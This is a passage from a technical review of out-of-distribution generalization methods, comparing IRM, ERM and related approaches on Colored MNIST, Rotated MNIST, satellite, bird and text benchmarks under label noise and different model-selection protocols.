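Kamath and colleagues' main example changes the colour settings along with the noise rate. Their formulas also apply when only the noise rate varies and colour stays wrong 10 and 20 percent of the time in the two training environments, as in the original dataset. The table gives squared loss and accuracy on the reversed test for this case, calculated from those formulas.

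| Label noise | Loss, ERM | Loss, linear IRM | Loss, shape only | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 97% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.423 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.832 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 10% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 10% | 75% |

Linear IRM has a higher loss at 10 percent label noise than at 25 percent. It selects a predictor that uses colour when the noise rate is between about 5 and 14.6 percent. Below 5 percent, that predictor still satisfies the invariance constraint, but linear IRM selects the predictor that uses only shape because it has a lower training loss.

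With these colour settings, however, linear IRM still does slightly better than ERM at 10 percent noise. Whether linear IRM does worse than ERM depends on the strength of the colour cue as well as the noise rate.

ERM's accuracy changes abruptly at 15 percent label noise, where colour becomes a stronger cue than shape. Raising the noise rate from 14 to 16 percent would reduce ERM's test accuracy from 86 to 10 percent.

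### Networks and finite samples

The failure is milder in trained networks. Kamath and colleagues trained the original fully connected network on Colored MNIST using squared loss and 100 random hyperparameter choices per method. In the original setting, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. With 10 percent noise, the two did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse.

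The theory assumes a perfect digit reader, unlimited data and an optimizer that finds the best solution. None of these assumptions holds for a real network. IRMv1's disadvantage became easier to see when Kamath and colleagues built a network that processes the grey digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model. It was clearest when they swapped the roles of the two cues, making colour the stable one. The failure was generally harder to see with logistic loss. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that IRMv1 loses its advantage at 10 percent noise than to the claim that it becomes worse than ERM.

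Small differences in label noise between environments can also make IRM fail. In the two-bit model with 25 percent noise and three environments, linear IRM finds the shape predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the noise rates to 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1 percent and shifted the colour rates by similar amounts to imitate sampling variation. No useful predictor was then exactly invariant, and linear IRM always predicted zero. These deviations are only slightly larger than expected in practice, since the noise rate in a sample of 25,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. IRMv1 still worked at moderate penalty weights but collapsed to the zero predictor when the weight was large enough.

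Exact IRM can't detect that the noise rate will change elsewhere if every training environment has 10 percent noise, and shape is a stable cue only while that rate stays the same. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family of environments in which this happens. The infinitely many training environments all have the same noise rate, and the rate changes only outside the range they cover.

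### When higher accuracy predicts worse accuracy elsewhere

Anyone choosing between models usually has plenty of in-distribution test data and little or none from the shifted distribution. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that higher in-distribution accuracy went with higher out-of-distribution accuracy across many datasets, models and hyperparameters, which makes the lack of shifted data less of a problem. The relation was close to linear, and they called it accuracy on the line. The trend that Taori and colleagues fitted to ImageNet models is an example.

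Later studies found exceptions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify label noise as one cause. They trained three-layer fully connected networks on a version of Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label. Network widths ranged from 16 to 2,048 units, which gave a spread of accuracies to compare.

Sanyal and colleagues used a modified version of Colored MNIST. Label and colour are correlated in 35 percent of the samples in one training environment and 70 percent in the other, and this correlation drops to 0.1 in the test set. They ran the experiment at four rates of label noise in the training data and left the test labels free of noise. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better out of distribution at the two lower noise rates, but did worse at the two higher ones.

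Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal through memorization. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details of the image that do not identify the digit. These details do little harm on new in-distribution images because they vary at random between images. If a shift pushes many of them in an unfavourable direction at once, their small effects add up and change the prediction.

Their theorem makes this precise for linear classifiers. It divides the features into a few signal features, which determine the true label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal alone. The theorem requires three things of the trained classifier:

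- Each nuisance feature that it uses has a weight of at least $\tau$ and at most $M$ in size.
- The shift pushes, on average, against those weights. A number $\gamma$ measures how strongly.
- It classifies the images by a small enough margin for the shift to overcome.

If the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features, its largest margin is $C$, and the shift has spread $\sigma$, then the probability that the shift changes a positive prediction is at least

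$$1 - e^{-\Gamma} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

For example, when $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C/k = 0.2$, the shift changes at least 36 percent of the predictions with 10 nuisance features and at least 99 percent with 100.

Sanyal and colleagues show that when one kind of linear model fits every training label exactly, fitting the wrong labels forces it to put a sizeable weight on at least one nuisance feature. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20 percent of the labels flipped, growing the training set added more wrong labels to fit, and the classifier used more nuisance features. In-distribution accuracy rose, but out-of-distribution accuracy fell. Without label noise, both rose as the training set grew. More data from the same noisy source can therefore make a model less robust, at least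 under this kind of shift.

The second condition is the weak point. In the simulation, Sanyal and colleagues first trained the classifier and then built a shift that pushed every nuisance feature against its learned weight. When they turned the shift away from this direction, the negative relation weakened and gradually became positive. A shift exactly perpendicular to the weights is very unlikely, as they argue, but in 299 dimensions a random direction is nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given one. A shift in an arbitrary direction would therefore usually do much less damage than theirs. The theorem fits better when something links the shift to what the model has learned, as a misleading colour does.

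### The same reversal on satellite images

Sanyal and colleagues repeated the test on another WILDS dataset, which contains satellite photographs labelled by land use. They kept five classes and arranged the training set so that 90 percent of the images followed a fixed pairing of region and class, such as Asia with military facilities and Europe with smokestacks. They then applied label noise with a probability of 50 percent. For the out-of-distribution test, they used the original WILDS test images, which date from a later period.

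Roughly 400 networks of five designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, were fine-tuned with different learning rates, widths and amounts of regularization. The outcome depended on the noise, the link between region and class, and whether the networks fitted every training label.

| Label noise | Region linked to class | Networks fit every label | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
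| None | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| 50% | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| 50% | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| 50% | No | Yes | Almost none |

So the digit result also held for much larger, pretrained networks on photographs. A set of digit runs took less than 30 minutes on one graphics processor, while a single satellite run took 9 to 15 hours.

The third row suggests that stopping training before the network fits the wrong labels is an easy precaution. Arpit and colleagues had already found on MNIST that stopping early protects in-distribution accuracy. The third row doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, because it also includes networks with stronger regularization or smaller widths.

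The satellite test does not show how often the reversal happens in practice. The experimenters added both the noise and the link between region and class themselves, as they did with the digits. A noise rate of 50 percent is also higher than the estimates Song and colleagues cite for real datasets. The result is still a good reason to check the relation on any dataset with many wrong labels.

### Noise concentrated in minority groups

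All of these experiments flip labels at a single rate for the whole dataset, but real errors may be more common in some groups than in others. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study label errors that fall on the images that contradict a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, these are images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

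Images whose background is not the usual one for their label matter because they are the only training examples that show the background to be unreliable. Many methods identify these images by their high loss and give them more weight. Mislabelled images also have a high loss, so these methods give them more weight too.

Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, avoids using the loss. It needs a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, and it works in three steps:

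1. Take the validation images from the minority groups as a reference set, and describe every image by the features of a pretrained network.
2. Within each recorded class, compute the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images onto the reference images, where cost grows with distance. This calculation, called optimal transport, gives each training image a score $f_i$, which is low if the image resembles the reference set.
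3. Train once in the ordinary way, with each image weighted in proportion to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer images.

Suppose someone has labelled a landbird on land as a waterbird. POTER compares it with waterbirds on land, finds that its features are far from theirs, and gives it little weight.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, under symmetric noise. Group DRO trains on whichever group has the highest loss and needs group labels for the training set. AFR gives more weight to high-loss images and retrains the last layer. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with similar ones.

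| Label noise | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 58.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 87.9 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 52.9 | 68.9 | 85.3 |

Without added label noise, the four methods are within three points of each other. With 30 percent label noise, they are more than 30 points apart, so a comparison on clean labels would not have shown this gap.

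When Jo and colleagues restricted the noise to the minority groups and raised it from 10 to 60 percent, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1 to 7.5 percent. POTER's was 78.3 percent at 60 percent noise. On CelebA, where the minority group is blond men, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4 to 63.7 percent, and POTER's was 84.8 percent at 60 percent noise.

KNN-RAD collapses at 60 percent noise because, with two classes, most of the labels in the affected groups are wrong, so an image's nearest neighbours tend to share its wrong label. POTER can do better because its reference images are correctly labelled, much as forward correction recovered in Patrini and colleagues' experiments when it was given the true transition matrix. POTER's advantage would presumably shrink without a good validation set, and Jo and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation.

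The POTER experiments on Colored MNIST used only the built-in label-noise rate of 25 percent. POTER reached 72.5 percent accuracy in the worst group, close to the 75 percent ceiling, while ERM reached 3.4 percent.

However, Colored MNIST already contains this concentrated kind of noise, because most training digits whose colour contradicts their shape have a flipped label. So in most of the images that could train a network not to rely on colour, the colour matches the given label and the shape does not.

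### IRM on text as noise rises

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares ERM and IRMv1 on text. Both methods train only a linear classifier, whose inputs are the 768 numbers that DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed, returns for each text. The methods therefore differ only in the objective.

One of their experiments closely follows Colored MNIST. They flip 20 percent of the labels, then insert a word associated with a class throughout the text. The word matches the label 70 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and never in the test environment. The table gives accuracy in percent.

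| Task | In-distribution, ERM | In-distribution, IRMv1 | Out-of-distribution, ERM | Out-of-distribution, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful or unhelpful book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| News topics, four classes | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Thriller or romance plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |

IRMv1 is 2 to 6 points less accurate than ERM in-distribution, but 38 to 58 points more accurate when the inserted word is misleading. When Grunenwald and colleagues raised the noise rate step by step, ERM's out-of-distribution accuracy collapsed, while IRMv1's stayed largely stable. The same happened when they created the misleading cue by selecting which texts to include instead of inserting words.

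They also tested a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies, although they resampled the texts to control its strength and flipped 25 percent of the labels. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy with the correlation reversed was 43 percent for ERM and 79 percent for IRMv1. IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM on every pair, but its accuracy on attorneys and paralegals was only 47 percent, slightly below guessing.

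These results seem to contradict Kamath and colleagues, who found that IRMv1 can fail on a far simpler problem. The noise rates explain much of the difference. In the two-bit model with logistic loss, the predictors that mislead IRMv1 exist only below about 7.7 percent noise. The text experiments in the table used 20 percent noise and the biographies 25 percent. At both rates, the model predicts that IRMv1 will work.

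The two-bit model also predicts ERM's collapse. On the two-class tasks with 20 percent noise, the inserted word matches the label 80 percent of the time on average, as often as a perfect reading of the text would. A real classifier makes some mistakes in reading the text, so the word is the better predictor, and more noise widens the gap.

The choice of measure explains the rest. Grunenwald and colleagues report accuracy, but in the two-bit model, ERM, linear IRM and exact IRM all have the same accuracy at low noise. Even if their noise sweep reached the range where IRMv1 fails, accuracy might not reveal the failure. Measuring the loss on the reversed test at about 5 percent noise would show whether the failure also occurs on text.

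## How the choice of protocol changes Colored and Rotated MNIST scores

On the reversed test set of Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 50 points in 2019. A year later, two researchers tuned both methods' hyperparameters equally and found that IRM led by either 35 points or almost nothing, depending on which images they used to choose among the trained models. On Rotated MNIST, this choice rarely matters because nearly every method scores about 98 percent.

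### DomainBed's protocol

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a program for comparing domain generalization methods. In domain generalization, a researcher trains a model on several domains and tests it on another from which it has seen no images. Domain adaptation is easier in this respect because it allows unlabelled images from the test domain during training.

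Papers in the field had used different networks, data and tuning, and some did not say how they chose their hyperparameters. DomainBed's first release put nine methods, including ERM, IRM and domain-adversarial training, through the same procedure on seven datasets. Two of these are Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. The other five contain larger pictures, such as photographs from different camera traps, or the same kinds of object in photographs, cartoons and sketches. The procedure has five steps:

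1. Hide one domain for testing and train on the others.
2. Set aside 20 percent of each domain's images for choosing models.
3. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
4. Choose among the models by a fixed selection rule.
5. Repeat with each domain hidden in turn, then run the whole study three times with new random choices.

DomainBed has three selection rules:

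- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on the images set aside from the training domains, pooled together.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each combination of hyperparameters several times, leaving out a different training domain each time. It picks the combination with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains and retrains with it on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, since it uses data the method is not supposed to have. To limit the advantage, they check each of the 20 models only once, at the end of training.

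Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks in total. The best method under each rule beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by 0.2 points with training-domain validation, 0.9 with leave-one-domain-out validation and 0.5 with test-domain validation. They attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, heavy data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They do not conclude that the other methods can never help.

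### Colored MNIST under the three rules

The three Colored MNIST domains have colour-flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Holding out the 0.9 domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed, reproduces the 2019 experiment. DomainBed also holds out each of the other two in turn. The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out domain.

| Selection rule | Method | 0.1 hidden | 0.2 hidden | 0.9 hidden | Average |
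|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test-domain | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

With training-domain validation, IRM scored 10.1 percent on the reversed domain, the score of a classifier that uses only colour. When the researchers used the reversed domain to choose among the 20 models, IRM reached 65.2 percent, close to its 2019 result, while ERM reached only 30.0 percent.

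These figures come from the first version of the paper. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) reprints later ones, in which ERM averages 57.8 percent and IRM 67.7 percent with test-domain validation. ERM scores 28.7 percent on the reversed domain. If IRM stayed near 73 percent on the other two domains, it would need about 58 percent on the reversed one to reach its average. Its lead there would then be about 29 points, somewhat smaller than before but still large.

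### Why validation on the training domains favours colour

When the reversed domain is hidden, the validation images come from the two training domains, where a classifier that uses only colour scores 85 percent and one that identifies every digit correctly scores 75 percent. The validation set has roughly 9,000 images, so its standard error is about 0.4 points, and sampling error will almost never reverse a ten-point gap. If any of the 20 models relies on colour, selecting by validation accuracy will favour it.

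Selecting models by training-domain validation removes IRM's advantage, because a random search can include runs with a penalty too weak to have much effect. Ramé and colleagues point out that this selection rule tends to favour weak penalties in general. Models with equal accuracy on the training domains can behave very differently elsewhere, and the rule does not measure that difference.

Leave-one-domain-out validation fails to favour stable features when the reversed domain is hidden. The experimenter trains on one of the two remaining domains and validates on the other. Colour predicts the label in both, so the colour classifier again averages 85 percent.

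With the 0.1 domain hidden, the training domains are 0.2 and 0.9, in which colour and label are linked in opposite directions. A network trained on only one of them learns a colour rule that scores 10 or 20 percent on the other. An untrained network scores 50 percent, so the selection rule can favour settings under which the network learns almost nothing. That probably explains why ERM and IRM both score just under 50 percent on the first two domains.

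Pooling the validation images also discards the difference between the two training domains, which IRM uses as evidence against colour. Researchers have suggested two selection rules that could use this difference, though neither is among DomainBed's three. Ramé and colleagues mention checking whether a model's confidence is well calibrated on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a proposal to select by a method's own loss, including its penalty. For the ideal classifiers in the earlier IRMv1 calculation, this second rule would favour the one that uses shape if the penalty had a fixed weight above about 19.

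Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, which requires assumptions about how test data relate to training data. They therefore consider a domain generalization method incomplete until its inventors specify a rule for choosing them. IRM's result with test-domain validation shows that good hyperparameters exist, but not how to find them with only the two training domains.

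### How the average conceals the failure

With training-domain validation, ERM does nearly as well as possible on two domains and fails almost completely on the third. Its average is 52.0 percent, about what guessing between two classes would give.

The other two test domains are easy because the training data then includes the reversed domain. With the 0.1 domain hidden, colour matches the label on 80 percent of images in one training domain and 10 percent in the other, or 45 percent overall. With the 0.2 domain hidden, it matches on 50 percent overall. Colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so ordinary training learns shape and scores close to the 75 percent ceiling. Only one of the three test domains measures resistance to a misleading colour, so averaging over all three reduces IRM's 35-point lead on that domain to 12 points.

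The Colored MNIST average can still strongly affect the overall comparison. In the 2020 results with test-domain validation, IRM averaged 69.2 percent over the seven datasets and ERM averaged 68.9 percent. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would trail by about 1.8 points. In the later figures, IRM trails overall, with 66.9 percent to ERM's 68.7, mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet, the largest dataset, fell from 36.0 to 28.0 percent, with a standard error of about five points.

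Fishr, the method that Ramé and his co-authors introduced, shows the same effect. It penalizes differences between domains in how much the gradients of the loss vary from image to image. With test-domain validation, it averages 70.8 percent over the seven datasets, 2.1 points more than ERM. About three-quarters of this lead comes from Colored MNIST. With training-domain validation, the lead is only 0.5 points, within the one-point margin that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for other methods.

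### The settings behind the 2019 result

Ramé and his co-authors also reran the 2019 experiment using its original code and settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | Fully connected, three layers, hidden width 390 |
| Learning rate | about 0.00049 |
| Weight of the penalty on large network weights | about 0.0011 |
| Training steps | 501 |
| Step at which the IRM penalty becomes strong | 190 |
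| IRM penalty weight after that step | about 91,257 |
| Images per batch | 25,000 |

The IRM penalty weight is so large that even slight use of colour adds more to the penalty than it takes off the ordinary loss. At this weight, the penalty of about 0.015 calculated earlier for the colour classifier becomes nearly 1,400, while the ordinary loss is below 1. But guessing has no penalty, so the network needs time to learn something useful before the strong penalty begins, and the score also depends on the step at which it begins.

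Ramé and colleagues report that these settings came from a random search over 50 trials, but they do not say which images Arjovsky and colleagues used to rank the trials. The ranking is unlikely to have used accuracy on the two training environments, because IRM scored only 70.8 percent there in 2019 and a classifier based on colour scores 85 percent. Unless all 50 trials had a strong penalty, ranking by that accuracy would have selected a weak one, as it seems to have done in DomainBed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore probably chose the settings using the reversed environment, or their knowledge that a good model should ignore colour. The 2019 score of 66.9 percent is thus more comparable to DomainBed's 65.2 percent than to DomainBed's 10.1 percent, though this does not make the 2019 result false.

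The protocols also differ in batch size, with the original code using an entire training environment in each batch and DomainBed drawing batch sizes between 8 and 512. IRM has to detect a 10-point difference between the environments in how often colour matches the label. The standard error of the measured difference is about 6 points with 64 images from each environment and 0.3 points with 25,000.

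An experiment with Fishr suggests that small batches can sharply lower accuracy. Ramé and colleagues compared a version that used each batch alone with one that averaged its statistics over successive batches. On the reversed domain, with test-domain validation, averaging raised accuracy from 34.0 to 58.9 percent. It also raised the accuracy of V-REx, which penalizes differences in average loss between domains, from 55.2 to 59.9 percent. They did not report the same test for IRM, though its penalty also depends on statistics from each batch.

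### Whether test-domain selection is legitimate

Ramé and colleagues argue that test-domain validation is the more realistic rule, because nobody would deploy a classifier in a new setting without labelling a few examples to check it. On Colored MNIST, 20 labelled images from the reversed domain would be enough to tell a colour classifier from a good shape classifier, since the first would get about two right and the second about 15.

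But a user with labelled images from the new domain could add them to the training set, where ERM could learn from them too, instead of using them only to choose among finished models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about the common task of classifying cartoons with a model trained on other kinds of picture. They say the easiest solution is to label some cartoons. DomainBed's test-domain rule also uses thousands of labelled images, more than a quick check would.

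Another drawback of selecting on the reversed domain is that it can favour a model that uses colour backwards over one that ignores colour. A classifier that always predicts the opposite of what colour indicated in training scores 90 percent there, compared with 75 percent for one that reads the digits perfectly.

In the 2019 set-up, one version of Fishr scored 65.6 percent in training, 73.8 percent on the reversed test images and 70.0 percent on grey ones. A network that ignored colour should score about the same on all three. The pattern suggests that, on some images, the network predicted the opposite of the label usually paired with that colour in training. Even so, this version had the highest test accuracy of any method in the comparison. Ramé and colleagues report training and grey-image accuracy next to the test score, which makes the problem visible.

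Both selection rules are useful, but their scores should not appear in the same ranking. Test-domain validation measures the best result a method can reach within 20 attempts, while training-domain validation measures the result someone gets without any information about the new domain.

### The ceiling on Rotated MNIST

Rotated MNIST has six domains, with digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. The classifier has to identify all ten digits. The labels have no added noise, and the rotation does not depend on the label. The table shows accuracy in percent on each hidden angle with training-domain validation.

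| Hidden angle | ERM | Range over the nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95.6 | 95.6–96.6 |
| 15° | 99.0 | 98.8–99.1 |
| 30° | 98.9 | 98.9–99.1 |
| 45° | 99.1 | 98.8–99.1 |
| 60° | 99.0 | 98.9–99.0 |
| 75° | 96.7 | 95.5–96.9 |

The four middle angles are easy because the training data include digits turned slightly less and slightly more. At 0 and 75 degrees, the network has to extrapolate beyond the angles in its training data, and the methods differ by about a point. Averaging over the six angles reduces a one-point gain at any one angle to less than 0.2 points.

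The nine methods average between 97.9 and 98.1 percent. The later figures in *Fishr*, which use test-domain validation, are 97.8 percent for ERM and 97.4 to 98.1 percent across all 18 methods. Most of the differences are about as large as the reported standard errors, so a ranking on this dataset is very weak evidence of which method is best.

Older papers reported much larger differences. Published averages rose from 87.6 percent in 2015 to 97.2 percent in 2019, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then reached 98.0 percent with ordinary training (ERM), but on different data. The usual version of Rotated MNIST turned the same 1,000 digits through all six angles, so a test digit also appeared in training at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak of test data and instead divided all 70,000 MNIST digits among the six angles, which left about 47,000 different digits for training.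 The earlier methods may still have been better than ERM on 1,000 digits, since the 98.0 percent result shows only that they are unnecessary with more data.

The selection rule had a large effect on one method, domain-adversarial training, which averaged 97.9 percent with training-domain validation but 89.1 percent with leave-one-domain-out validation. The lower average probably reflects an occasional failed run, because it includes a score of 78.1 percent at 15 degrees with a standard error of 16.5 points. A reader who saw only the leave-one-domain-out result could mistake an unlucky choice of hyperparameters for a general weakness in handling rotation.

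### Different datasets under the same name

Comparisons across papers are even less reliable for Colored MNIST, because researchers have changed the data as well as the tuning. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy under shift of 90.0 percent for ERM and 91.0 percent for IRM after training on 2,000 images. In 2019, ERM scored 17.1 percent after training on 50,000. The table lists ERM's accuracy in six experiments called Colored MNIST.

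| Experiment | Label noise | What the score measures | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2019 | 25% | Reversed test set | 17.1 |
| DomainBed, 2020, training-domain validation | 25% | Average of three test domains | 52.0 |
| 2019 set-up without label flips, 2022 | None | Reversed test set | 91.8 |
| Jo and colleagues, 2026 | 25% | Worst group | 3.4 |
| 2,000 training images, 2026 | Not stated | Shifted test set | 90.0 |
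| Very different training environments, 2026 | Not stated | Worst group | 76 |

The third row comes from Ramé and colleagues, who kept the original colours and hyperparameters but left out the label flips. ERM scored 14.0 percent in their rerun with flips and 91.8 percent without them. IRM scored 82.2 percent without flips, so removing the noise also reversed the ranking of the two methods.

Zhou and colleagues do not state how they turn digits into labels, how many labels they flip or how colour relates to the label in the test set. However, a classifier given only grey images scores 93.0 percent, far above the original dataset's 75 percent ceiling, so at most about 7 percent of their test labels can be random flips. If the training labels are similarly clean, using colour instead of shape would probably do little to reduce ERM's training error.

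The training environments differ too. Zhou and colleagues vary the gap between the environments' colour-flip rates, which they use as a measure of diversity. The gap is 0.4 in their experiment with 2,000 images, compared with 0.1 in the 2019 setup. In their theory, which covers linear models of Gaussian data, the number of examples needed to find the stable features is inversely proportional to the square of the diversity. Quadrupling the gap would then reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 16.

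When the gap between the environments' flip rates is very large, pooling may make the task easier for ERM as well. With two equal-sized environments whose flip rates differ by 0.8, colour can match the label on at most 60 percent of the pooled images. In that setting, ERM reached 92 percent on average and 76 percent in the worst group, while IRM reached 95 and 84 percent.

Some methods also use information that IRM lacked in 2019. Jo and colleagues' POTER used pretrained features and a correctly labelled validation set with known groups. Comparing its 72.5 percent with IRM's 66.9 percent would therefore mix the effect of the method with that of the extra information.

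Other recent versions also change the task, as *Shortcut Invariance* did by training with a single colour-flip rate. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* considers cases where the environment affects the label directly, as when hospitals apply different criteria for the same diagnosis. In such cases, no representation of the image can in general make the label independent of the hospital. The paper aims for good average predictions across new environments from the same population. A cue that varies between environments can still help with this, so a low score on a deliberately reversed test set would not necessarily mean the method had failed.

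The accuracy of a network trained on grey images gives a rough way to compare experiments with different ceilings. In 2019, IRM closed 89 percent of the gap between ERM and this grey-image network. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 images, ERM was three points below the grey-image network, and IRM scored one point higher than ERM. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between IRM and ERM is about 0.7 points, so that gain may be due to chance.
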